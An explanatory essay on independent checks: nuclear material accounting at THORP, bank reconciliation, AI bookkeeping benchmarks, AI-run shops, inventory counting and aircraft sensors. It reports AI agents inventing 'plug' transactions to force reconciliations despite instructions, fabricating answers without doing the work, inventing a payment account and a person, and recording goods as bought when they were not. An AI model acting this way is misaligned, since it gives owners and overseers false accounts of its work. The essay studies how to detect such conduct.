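On 20 April 2005, a camera inspection of a sealed cell at THORP found a pool of dissolved nuclear fuel. About 83 cubic meters had leaked from a severed pipe, according to *Culture clubbed*, Nuclear Engineering International's account of the British regulator's report. The liquid held about 22 tonnes of fuel, mostly uranium, with around 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities. The leak began before 28 August 2004 and went undetected for about eight months, although it was probably small until January. The cell's steel lining contained all the liquid, and the regulator found no evidence of harm to workers or the public.

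The pipe fed one of two *accountancy tanks*, which hung from load cells so that staff could weigh their contents precisely. Late in the design process, concern about earthquakes had led engineers to remove the blocks that kept the tanks from swaying. From 1996, operators stirred the tanks for longer, and while the tanks were only partly full, to see whether this would make the accountancy measurements more accurate. The extra movement eventually broke the pipe, as Burrows and colleagues explain, and so helped cause the leak.

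The plant's safety case assumed that staff would detect a leak of this kind within days. They had several chances to do so:

- **The level gauge.** A gauge measured the liquid in the sump, the low point where a leak collects. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, report that it had been in a "low" alarm state for 85 percent of its operating time since 2000. Supervisors took low alarms less seriously than high ones. On 15 January 2005 the reading jumped by 8 cm, then returned to normal. When staff reset the gauge after the leak, it went from 0.2 to 1.8 meters. Livens and Bodel blame a stuck float, while Burrows and colleagues blame low air flow and a faulty pressure sensor.
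- **Sump samples.** The sump should have held only dilute acid. A sample from 28 August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per liter, and samples from a second sump contained 9 grams in November and about 60 in February. Nobody acted on them. The computer link from the laboratory was down in August, so the laboratory faxed the first result, and nobody entered it until the leak came to light. On five other occasions during the leak, the sampler came back empty and nobody tried again.
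- **Temperature and volume.** The cell grew warmer from January onward, but operators did not normally monitor its temperature. Computer records also showed that less liquid was reaching the accountancy tank than the previous tank had sent, a gap that became noticeable only once the leak was large. Operators did not routinely look at those records either.

The alarm screens made matters worse. New alarms pushed older ones onto later pages, and operators also saw alarms from parts of the plant they were not responsible for, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, which cites the regulator's report.

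The accounts finally led to the discovery. For each batch of customers' fuel, THORP staff calculated from reactor records how much uranium and plutonium it should have contained, then compared that with the amount measured in the accountancy tanks. An earlier article in Nuclear Engineering International on the operator's own inquiry gives the sequence. In August 2004 the difference was 0.59 percent, against a normal margin of ±0.45 percent. On 17 March 2005 it was 3 percent for the fuel processed between September and January. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff put it down to an error in a complex calculation, and the plant kept running. Results of 3.9 and 9 percent followed on 13 and 14 April.

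Safeguards staff then traced the old sump samples and asked for a camera inspection over the weekend of 16 April. Operations managers did not know why the inspection was urgent, and it took place on 19 April. The pool came into view the next day, 34 days after the 3 percent result.

The August difference was only slightly outside the margin, so understandably nobody stopped the plant. The March difference was nearly seven times the margin. Rechecking the arithmetic first was sensible, because the margin allowed for measurement errors but not calculation mistakes, and early figures for the next batch of fuel had shown no significant loss. But by then the laboratory had found uranium in the sumps three times, and anyone who compared those results with the accounts would have had strong evidence of a leak. Everyone the inquiry interviewed had believed that such a large discrepancy must be a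 paperwork error.

The balance was also slow to detect leaks. Its figures could take more than a month to produce after a batch of fuel was finished. Its purpose was to show that the material had not gone to weapons, and Livens and Bodel note that nobody had intended it for monitoring the plant. It detected this leak because the loss was huge and the staff who ran it did not depend on the faulty gauge. The operator pleaded guilty to three offences and paid a fine of £500,000.

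### Why plants also use seals and cameras

A balance with a 24 kg standard deviation will usually miss an 8 kg theft, and a yearly or half-yearly inventory may expose even a large one too late. The IAEA estimates that turning pure plutonium oxide into metal bomb components would take one to three weeks. A broken seal or a recording of someone moving a container can reveal a problem before the next inventory, without anyone measuring plutonium to within a fraction of a percent.

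Cameras also help show that the measurements cover every transfer. Staff can measure only the transfers that pass a key measurement point, and material carried out through another door will appear in the balance as a loss that may be too small to notice. The IAEA's rules call for containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and similar measures) to help ensure that the flow measurements are complete. A plant needs cameras on the routes around its scales for the same reason that the claim in the email example needed a gateway no message could bypass.

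Seals also save work. When a reactor runs for 18 months between refuelings, inspectors cannot measure the fuel in its core every year. They rely instead on a seal that has stayed in place since the last inspection, and check the fuel itself when the core is next open.

Neither seals nor cameras measure the amount of material. A seal check shows only whether someone has tampered with the seal, so an intact seal proves very little if the drum held less than recorded when it was closed. The IAEA lists tampering with its seals and cameras among the ways a state might hide a theft. Another is to borrow material from a second plant during an inspection so that the stock looks complete. Inspectors counter this by visiting both plants at the same time, so that the same plutonium can't be counted twice.

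## Bookkeeping agents and the bank statement

Money in a bank account is much easier to measure than plutonium in a tank. The bank counts every cent and writes its own statement, which the company's bookkeeper can't change. *Bank reconciliation* compares that statement with the company's books. Neither side has any measurement error, so the tolerance can be zero, and even a $15 difference has a cause that someone can find.

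### A month of a shop's books

Suppose an agent keeps the books for the shop that sells oat milk. It uses double-entry bookkeeping, which records each amount in two accounts. A payment for stock, for example, reduces cash and increases inventory. This is the shop's March:

| Event | Cash in the agent's books | Other account | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $5,000 | | $5,000 |
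| Payment for 40 cartons of oat milk | −$120 | Inventory | −$120 |
| Payment for a new refrigerator | −$1,400 | Repairs | −$1,400 |
| Card sales | +$2,300 | Sales | +$2,300 |
| Rent check, mailed 30 March | −$900 | Rent | Not yet cleared |
| Cash takings, deposited 31 March | +$650 | Sales | Not yet posted |
| Monthly bank fee | Not recorded | | −$15 |
| **Closing balance** | **$5,530** | | **$5,765** |

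The closing balances differ by $235. Most of that is timing, because the bank has not yet processed the rent check (an *outstanding check*) or the cash takings (a *deposit in transit*). The fee is a real omission from the books. Adjusting each side for what it lacks gives the same figure:

$$\text{bank: } 5{,}765 + 650 - 900 = 5{,}515 \qquad\qquad \text{books: } 5{,}530 - 15 = 5{,}515$$

Models that skip the deposit in transit do badly at this task, according to the developer of a test described in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*.

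The books still contain an error. A new refrigerator is equipment, and the shop should spread its cost over the years it will use it. The agent recorded it as a repair, so the books understate March's profit by nearly $1,400. The bank balance is correct anyway, because $1,400 did leave the account. Errors of this kind are common. In Digits' *Latest LLM benchmark*, the best setup of a general-purpose model put 87 percent of transactions in the right category. (Digits sells a competing product, for which it reports 97.8 percent.)

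A reconciliation also proves little if the agent copied its books from the bank statement. Students build their books this way in AI Lab Library's teaching exercise *Step 5, Bank reconciliation (Compute · deterministic → you confirm)*. The books would match the bank perfectly, so the exercise adds a deposit in transit and an outstanding check to give students something to reconcile. Similarly, a nuclear operator who calculates waste as receipts minus product, instead of measuring it, gets a perfect balance.

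### Order, delivery note and invoice

Many companies use *three-way matching* before they pay a supplier. They compare the order, the delivery note and the invoice, and hold the payment if the quantities or prices disagree. If the shop orders 40 cartons at $3 each, receives 36 and gets a bill for 40, the match exposes a $12 overcharge. Bank reconciliation would miss it, because the books and the bank would both show a payment of $120.

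| Error | Bank reconciliation | Three-way matching |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $120 and records $102 | Catches it | Misses it |
| The agent omits the bank fee | Catches it | Misses it |
| The supplier delivers 36 cartons and bills for 40 | Misses it | Catches it |
| The agent pays an invoice twice and records both payments | Misses it | Catches it if each order can support only one payment |
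| The agent records the refrigerator as a repair | Misses it | Misses it |

Three-way matching compares the purchase order, the goods receipt and the invoice, and it works only if different parties write them. The agent usually writes the order, so someone else has to record what arrived. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a company agent that resolves discrepancies between goods receipts and invoices. If such an agent can edit the receipt, it can resolve a discrepancy by changing the quantity received from 36 to 40 to match the invoice.

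### Forced balances in AccountingBench

In July 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which tested whether language models could keep a company's books month after month. The benchmark used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant. Readers quoted Penrose's report in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on frontpage, and members of the benchmark team answered questions there.

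The team gave the models the company's transaction records, tools for searching them and running code, and eight months of earlier entries as a guide to categorizing transactions. Each month, each model started a new session with the books it had left the month before. It had to reconcile its ledger with outside statements by identifying the transactions that accounted for any difference. The instructions allowed small differences for pending items, such as weekly payouts from the payment company Stripe.

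After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). A team member wrote that Claude and Grok 4 stayed within the range of human accountants for the first few months. Later the balances were off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars. The typical error may have been larger, because Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy.

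The models kept passing the reconciliation checks while their books got worse. Penrose explains that a model could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. One agent, stuck on sign errors, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Accountants use the term *plug* for an entry made up to close a gap, and *forced balance* for a balance that depends on one.

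Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. A team member wrote that the instruction reduced the behavior at first, but the models eventually ignored it. Penrose also wrote that a human accountant would never behave this way, but one commenter told another reader that bookkeepers very commonly create transactions to make the books reconcile. Another commenter noticed that a few models gave up instead, and said those were the ones to use. When a model gives up in March, the owner at least learns that the books don't reconcile and can do something about it.

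Early errors also made later months harder. In one case, a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from its statement by more than $100,000. Faced with gaps like this, the models tended to do nothing or to make a first pass without removing duplicates, so the next month started with worse books. Forcing the books to balance makes this more likely, because it removes the warning while the original mistake is still recent.

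Some errors involved no forcing, such as when Claude recorded a web hosting bill as a software subscription instead of cost of goods sold. As with the shop's refrigerator, that mistake doesn't change the bank balance.

### APEX-Accounting and later scores

The models tested on AccountingBench are now more than a year old. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine newer ones on 160 tasks at ten fictional companies. The data company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, a finance software company. In a typical task, the agent gets a short request, finds the relevant files among spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records, and returns an answer. Accountants wrote an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Each model attempted every task eight times.

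| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully correct on a typical attempt | Tasks fully correct at least once in eight | Tasks fully correct all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |

Claude Fable 5 solved 20.1 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts and 1.9 percent, or about three tasks, every time. If it had the same 9.5 percent chance on every task, it would solve about 55 percent at least once and almost none all eight times. Its successes were therefore concentrated in a few tasks, and rerunning a failed task would rarely succeed. No model ever fully solved 93 of the 160 tasks.

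These rates would understate how well agents do ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the companies on which earlier models had scored worst.

One public sample task shows how a wrong category can go unnoticed in a reconciliation. A law firm asked the agent to compare its ledger of costs advanced for clients with the matching account in its main books, and to look for misclassified costs. Both balances were $0.00, but the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an ordinary expense instead of as client advances. Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the balances matched, proposed relabeling $2,950 of other costs, and said the main books needed no dollar adjustment. It met 11 of the 24 criteria. It had retrieved the bills but hadn't opened the document that explained how to treat them, and it took the zero balance as evidence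 that nothing was missing.

Scores have risen since then. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5 percent of criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4. The margins of error are nearly five points each way, so the three are effectively tied. The benchmark now has 100 tasks, so the 15-point rise in the top score since July is not a clean measure of progress. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still describes the best models as fully completing only a small share of tasks on the first try.

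### Why these scores do not measure honesty

In APEX-Accounting, another language model grades the agent's final answer without seeing how the agent reached it. This grader agreed with human experts on 97.1 percent of criteria, but it gives a lucky guess at a balance the same credit as a correct calculation. It also penalizes an honest mistake as much as a discrepancy the agent knowingly hid.

The researchers also removed 24 candidate tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for more information, because there were too few to analyze well and a person would have had to answer the agent. But on those tasks, an agent would have earned credit for honestly saying "I can't reconcile this."

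Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* explains that a model might identify a discrepancy early on, then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. This could suggest dishonesty, but an honesty test would have to establish whether the model had lost track of its finding or was reporting something it had reason to think false.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It looks for answers that agents reached without doing the work. Most of the cases it found were fabrications, in which the agent gave the correct value without having seen it in anything it read or in the output of any code it ran. Across 97 tasks, GPT-Sol skipped the work on half of its runs, and Claude Opus and Sonnet did so on roughly one in eight. Among the runs that the benchmark had recorded as passes, GPT-Sol skipped the work on 10 of 21 and Opus on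 1 of 22.

The researchers also tested the detector by inserting correct answers into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the inserted value had no source, and 2 of 45 runs in which code had produced it. A company could likewise check where each amount in its ledger came from.

### When the agent writes one side of the comparison

Let $B$ be the bank balance after timing adjustments and $L$ the cash balance in the agent's books. If the agent can add any entry it likes, it can add one for $e = B - L$, and then

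$$L + e = L + (B - L) = B,$$

whatever $L$ was. The check would pass for any set of books, so a pass is no evidence that the entries are right. The cash total does end up correct. The false half of the plug goes into another account, such as sales or repairs, for which the bank has no figure.

The agent could also leave its entries unchanged and claim a deposit in transit that doesn't exist. This is easier to catch, because a real deposit would appear on the next statement. Someone who checks that statement can discover the false claim within a few days or weeks.

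One fix is to send the bank data straight from the bank to storage that the agent can read but not change. This prevents the agent from editing the statement, but it would not have stopped the forced balances in AccountingBench, where the models changed their own books.

The company therefore also needs to restrict what the agent can write. It can require every ordinary entry to cite a document from someone else, such as a bank line or a supplier's invoice, and have a program compare the amount, date and payee. Each bank line should support only one payment entry, or an agent could reuse an old transaction to fill a gap. The program should also check that every bank line has a matching entry, to catch missing entries.

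There are working examples of parts of this design:

- In *Anchor* (2026), a benchmark that uses the business software Odoo, the agent can type any price into a purchase order. A checker that added up those prices would reward an agent for typing small ones. Anchor's checker instead multiplies the quantity by the price in the vendor's offer, and separately penalizes an order whose price doesn't match.
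- In *Can your agent balance these books* (2026), a demonstration by an accounting software vendor, the agent added every entry through an import command and never edited the ledger by hand. This was one run on synthetic data. The vendor points out that the agent still chose the categories, and the software's structural checks do not test that choice.
- Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, rebuilt balance sheets from the models' own entries and compared them with the balance sheets the models reported. A machine-written summary on PulseAugur describes significant gaps between the two, and plausible entries that the models had failed to link to supporting documents.

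A citation rule can't cover every entry, because some legitimate entries have no bank line or invoice to cite. At the end of a month, a bookkeeper adds *adjusting entries* for costs such as wear on equipment or electricity the shop has used but not yet been billed for. A plug can easily pass as one of these, so a person should review every adjusting entry, including the small ones.

The sample output in Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* shows why this review needs more than a summary. Claude lists a missing bank fee of $35.00, missing interest of $12.45 and a duplicate payment of $234.00, which total $281.45. It also prepares 13 journal entries totaling $2,563.23. The other entries may all be proper, but an owner who read only the three listed items before approving all 13 entries would approve more than $2,200 in adjustments unseen.

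Reviewers need the underlying documents too. In one APEX-Accounting failure, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written authorization. A program that checked only whether the entry cited a document would have accepted the entry. The human panel's results in the Hearsay experiment suggest that reading the ledger more carefully wouldn't help much either.

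The owner should also let the agent finish the month with an unexplained difference, as long as it is clearly labeled as unexplained. If the agent can finish only by bringing the difference to zero, the check rewards it for inventing an entry.

### Receipts and photographs from the party being checked

Requiring documents helps only if the agent, or the person claiming the money, can't forge them. *From dummy data to deepfakes*, an article from the chartered accountants' body ICAEW, includes a demonstration in which ChatGPT produced a fake receipt in 20 seconds. Such fakes can include real merchants' logos and plausible tax numbers. Some contain sums that don't add up, but the forger can usually fix those with small edits. The demonstration doesn't show how often people submit forged receipts.

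Forged paperwork is much older than AI, and accountants already have checks against it. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting* (Thornton et al., 2025) lists bank reconciliation and supplier verification among them. These checks still work against a perfect-looking forgery because they don't depend on how the document looks. If an employee claims a $90 dinner on the company card, the card statement will show whether the company paid the restaurant $90. If the employee claims to have paid in cash, the company has no bank record to compare with the receipt, which may be the only evidence.

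Bank reconciliation doesn't catch a forged invoice that the company has paid. The money leaves the account and the agent records the payment accurately, so the books match the bank statement. Three-way matching can prevent the payment, because the forger would also need an order and a delivery note. A call to the supplier can also prevent it, as long as the caller takes the phone number from an older record and not from the invoice.

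A courier's photograph of a delivery has the same weakness as an employee's receipt. An image generator can fake a picture of a carton on a doorstep, and a real photograph may show last week's delivery or somebody else's door. Software that looks for signs of AI generation would miss a real photograph of the wrong delivery. A customer's confirmation is better evidence because it doesn't come from the courier.

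The same applies to a bookkeeping agent that keeps its supporting documents in a folder it controls. The company can fix this by having suppliers send invoices to an archive that the agent can read but not write to.

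## AI-run shops and the stock on the shelf

A shop's owner can't tell what is on the shelf from invoices alone, even if they are all genuine. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has put agents in charge of several real shops, and the agents' mistakes give some idea of what a stock count can and can't detect. In each shop, people handle the goods, while the agent decides what to buy and how much to charge.

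### The office shop

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it in 2025. According to Anthropic, Claudius could search the web, talk to customers on Slack, change prices, and email Andon Labs to order goods or ask for restocking. Its instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, hold about 30 of each product, and keep its balance above $0 to avoid bankruptcy.

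The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a cube. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. It also described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there.

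Claudius tracked its cash in its own notes, but Venmo also had a record of the payments. Andon Labs, which was also the wholesaler (Claudius wasn't told this), knew what it had delivered, and anyone could open the refrigerator and count the stock.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could collect payment before ordering, but it could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Nobody can say how much the cost figures contributed, because the model, tools and instructions had all changed and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

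Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead before another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Two copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, and Anthropic concluded that Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots, so Cash's approval was weak evidence that a decision was sound.

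Cash's figures needed checking too. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. A reader can find that error with a calculator, but needs the checkout or payment records to check the revenue figure.

### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff, and it watches the shop through security cameras. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, 2026, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*).

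By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. These figures come from an SFGate reporter's account of a visit, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Monitors in the shop display its sales to the dollar, but the sales record depends partly on Luna. Customers pick up a telephone, tell Luna what they are buying and tap a card. The card company records the amount, while Luna identifies the product. When the reporter asked for an Olipop, a soda, Luna misheard it as "lollipop" and the reporter had to correct it. If Luna had charged for another product at the same price, the payment would have matched the recorded sale, and the error would have shown up only in the stock on the shelf.

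The cameras have a related weakness because Luna can misread their photographs. It has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. A photograph is an independent record if Luna can't alter it, but Luna's description of it is a self-report.

Luna's account of its own independence is also a self-report. When asked for logs separating human decisions from AI ones, Luna writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. But people were heavily involved in at least one important decision, the dismissal of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider the worker's position. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab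 reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The Stockholm café also opened in April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. It hires staff, orders supplies and instructs the baristas through Slack. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It was still unprofitable in November. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

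Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can use at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

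Wholesalers' invoices, the bank balance and the baristas all provided evidence of these purchases. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the baristas filled a publicly visible shelf with the strangest things Mona had bought and called it the "Hall of Shame".

A falling bank balance shows that a business is losing money, but not how much of the loss comes from bad purchasing and how much from rent, wages or the cost of the model.

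### Which mistakes a count would catch

The table also includes a mistake from another Andon Labs trial, in which an agent called Vendo bought supplies for a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they had not been. Vendo then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

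| Mistake or claim | Would a stock count help? | Other useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vendo notes goods as procured that it never bought | Yes, the goods are missing | Delivery notes |
| Mona buys more napkins than the café needs | Yes, when compared with how fast the café uses them | Past invoices |
| Mona orders bread too late | Yes, if someone counts before it runs out | Delivery times |
| An employee tells Claudius that people are stealing | Yes, when compared with deliveries and sales | Camera footage |
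| Claudius sells cubes below cost | No | Purchase and sale prices |
| Claudius sends customers to an invented payment account | Only if the checkout has no sale for the missing goods | Payment records |
| Mona buys eggs that the café can't cook | No, the eggs match the order | The baristas |
| Claudius invents a conversation with Sarah | No | Andon Labs' staff |

An ordinary reconciliation would not catch the excess napkins. Mona ordered 6,000, and if 6,000 arrived and nobody had used any, the count would match the books. The problem shows up when the stock is divided by the rate of use. At ten purchases a day and three napkins per purchase, 6,000 napkins would last 200 days. A program could do this calculation before every order and hold any purchase that would bring the stock above, say, 60 days' use. This would work even if Mona had forgotten its earlier orders, as long as the stock figure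 came from a physical count and not from Mona's notes.

The same program would not have caught Mona's purchase of 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A count would confirm both purchases, but someone who knows the kitchen has to judge whether they make sense.

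A stock count reveals a giveaway only if nobody recorded it. If Claudius gives away a cube and the checkout records a sale at $0, the count matches the books and the accounts show the lost revenue. If nobody records the gift, the count comes up one cube short, as it would after a theft.

In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee told Claudius that several people had taken items without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic's account doesn't mention anyone counting the stock in the refrigerator. A count would have cost less than a security officer and shown whether anything was missing.

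### How shops keep stock records accurate

*Shrinkage* is stock that is in a shop's records but missing from the shop. Shops calculate it with the same balance nuclear plants use, counting deliveries as receipts and counting sales and recorded waste as shipments.

Counting everything at once can mean closing the shop, so many retailers use *cycle counting*, in which staff count a few products at a time in rotation. They count expensive and fast-selling products more often. Suppose a shop has 200 products, and its staff count 40 of them every week, 60 every four weeks and 100 every ten weeks. That makes 40 + 15 + 10 = 65 counts a week, or about nine a day. A missing item can go unnoticed for up to a week in the first group and up to ten weeks in the last.

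Here is a made-up weekly count for an office refrigerator, with no recorded waste:

| Product | Last count | Delivered | Sold | Expected | Counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 18 | 48 | 41 | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| Plain sparkling water | 20 | 24 | 19 | 25 | 21 | −4 |
| Lemon sparkling water | 20 | 24 | 27 | 17 | 21 | +4 |
| Protein bars | 12 | 36 | 25 | 23 | 14 | −9 |
| Tungsten cubes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

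The owner has set a tolerance of two units for drinks and snacks and zero for the cubes, because one lost cube costs more than a shelf of cola. The missing cola is within the tolerance, so nobody investigates it.

The counts for the two waters are each off by four, in opposite directions. Customers probably took plain water and tapped lemon on the iPad. If both cost the same, the shop has lost no money, but its records will lead the agent to order too much lemon and too little plain. A total for the whole refrigerator would hide this, because the two errors cancel.

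Someone should first recount the protein bars and look in the storeroom for an unopened box that might hold the nine missing ones, then check whether the supplier billed for 36 bars but sent 27. The Slack messages may show that the agent promised somebody free bars. If none of this accounts for the shortage, theft becomes likely. At a cost of $1.50 per bar and $0.60 for the one missing can of cola, the week's shrinkage is $14.10. Retailers usually express shrinkage as a share of sales, which would be 6 percent on sales of $235.

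Two precautions make such a count more reliable. The person counting shouldn't see the expected number, because someone who knows there should be 23 bars may stop looking carefully or just write 23. The count should also take place while nobody is buying or restocking, or the figures will refer to different moments.

The owner also has to decide who counts the stock. An attendant can count it independently of Luna, but could hide their own thefts. The worker Luna dismissed had also charged snacks to the shop's card, according to SFGate. Rotating the job between people makes theft harder to hide. As with adjusting entries in the books, a person should approve any waste or stock correction the agent enters. Otherwise, the agent could record the nine missing bars as damaged.

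### Starbucks and the automated count

Counting stock by hand takes time, so a camera that did it automatically would be an attractive check on a purchasing agent. Starbucks tried automated counting with software from NomadGo, a company in Redmond, Washington, which announced in September 2025 that the software was going into more than 11,000 Starbucks locations in North America (NomadGo, 2025). Workers pointed a tablet at a shelf or refrigerator, and the software identified and counted the products using the tablet's camera and a laser depth sensor.

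NomadGo claimed 99 percent accuracy and counts up to eight times faster than by hand. Starbucks' technology chief said stores using the system counted their stock eight times more often, according to Restaurant Dive. The first eightfold figure is for speed and the second is for frequency, and neither makes a count correct.

In February 2026 Reuters reported that Starbucks' AI inventory app often miscounted or mislabeled items. According to The Next Web's summary of that reporting, *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*, the app confused similar products, such as oat milk and dairy milk, and Starbucks' own launch video showed it missing a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting the bottles beside it. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, as saying that the tool "started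 off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". Stores had to rearrange their storage for the app. Wrong counts also led to wrong shipments, and a store could receive too little of a product if the app overcounted it.

According to *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026), Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April that it was dropping the tool, which by then was in 11,300 stores. Employees learned about six weeks later, in May, from a memo that told them to count milk and drink ingredients by hand, as they did everything else.

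Starbucks said it dropped the tool to standardize how stores count inventory, and that it was also moving toward more frequent, daily deliveries. NomadGo's chief executive, David Greschler, called the decision a complete surprise and attributed it to a change in leadership and strategy. Neither blamed accuracy, but Starbucks did share a comment from an employee who was glad to see the tool go and wrote that "the execution was proving difficult". There is good evidence that the app miscounted in some stores. This may plausibly have contributed to the decision to standardize on hand counts, but Starbucks hasn't said so.

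Better counts might not have kept the shelves full. Starbucks has acknowledged that in early 2024, fewer than a third of deliveries to its distribution centers arrived complete and on time.

### Testing the instrument against a manual count

NomadGo's 99 percent and the employees' complaints could both be accurate, because "99 percent accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose the app identifies each bottle correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 20 bottles on a shelf right is

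$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

so nearly one such shelf in five contains an error. If accuracy instead means getting the total number of items right, the app can score perfectly while confusing the milks. A refrigerator might hold ten cartons of oat milk and ten of dairy, and the app might report six and fourteen. The total of 20 is correct, but the store will receive oat milk it doesn't need and may run out of dairy. Such a confusion can also recur in every store that stocks the same cartons, so averaging over thousands of stores wouldn't remove it.

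A buyer can test for this before relying on the tool, using shelves as crowded as they normally are. Right after a scan, before anyone moves anything, two people separately count the same shelf by hand without seeing the app's figures. Two people count because manual counts are also error-prone, as NomadGo itself says. If they disagree, they count again together. The buyer then compares the hand count with the app's figures for each product.

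The test needs to be fairly large. To be 95 percent confident that the app gets at least 99 percent of product counts exactly right, a buyer needs $n$ comparisons without a single error, where

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 299.$$

With one error, the number of comparisons needed rises to 473. The formula applies to independent comparisons, so they should be spread over many stores and products. Three hundred scans of one tidy refrigerator would give little information about errors elsewhere.

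A single test before launch would also miss the kind of decline Addison described, which might come from new packaging or from shelves gradually becoming disordered again. Continued spot checks would take little work for each store. If each of 11,300 stores hand-counted two randomly chosen products a week, the company would have 22,600 weekly comparisons, enough to show which products the app was mixing up and whether it was getting worse.

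## Several sensors for one quantity in aircraft

Aircraft designers install several sensors for the same quantity because the aircraft's computers don't have time to repeat a measurement when readings disagree, the way a person can recount a shelf. *Redundancy* means having more measurements than are needed to determine a quantity, so that a computer or a person can compare them.

Three of the four accidents below involve sensors for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the sides of the nose measure the angle by turning with the airflow.

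A computer that reads only one vane has nothing to compare the reading with. With two vanes, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which vane is wrong. With three, it can drop the reading that disagrees with the other two and carry on.

Readings rarely match exactly, so a *majority vote* needs a tolerance. The computer rejects a reading that is too far from the others and uses the rest. Alternatively, it can take the *middle value*. If three vanes read 4, 5 and 22 degrees, the average is 10.3 but the middle value is 5. As long as only one vane is wrong, the middle value stays within the range of the two good readings.

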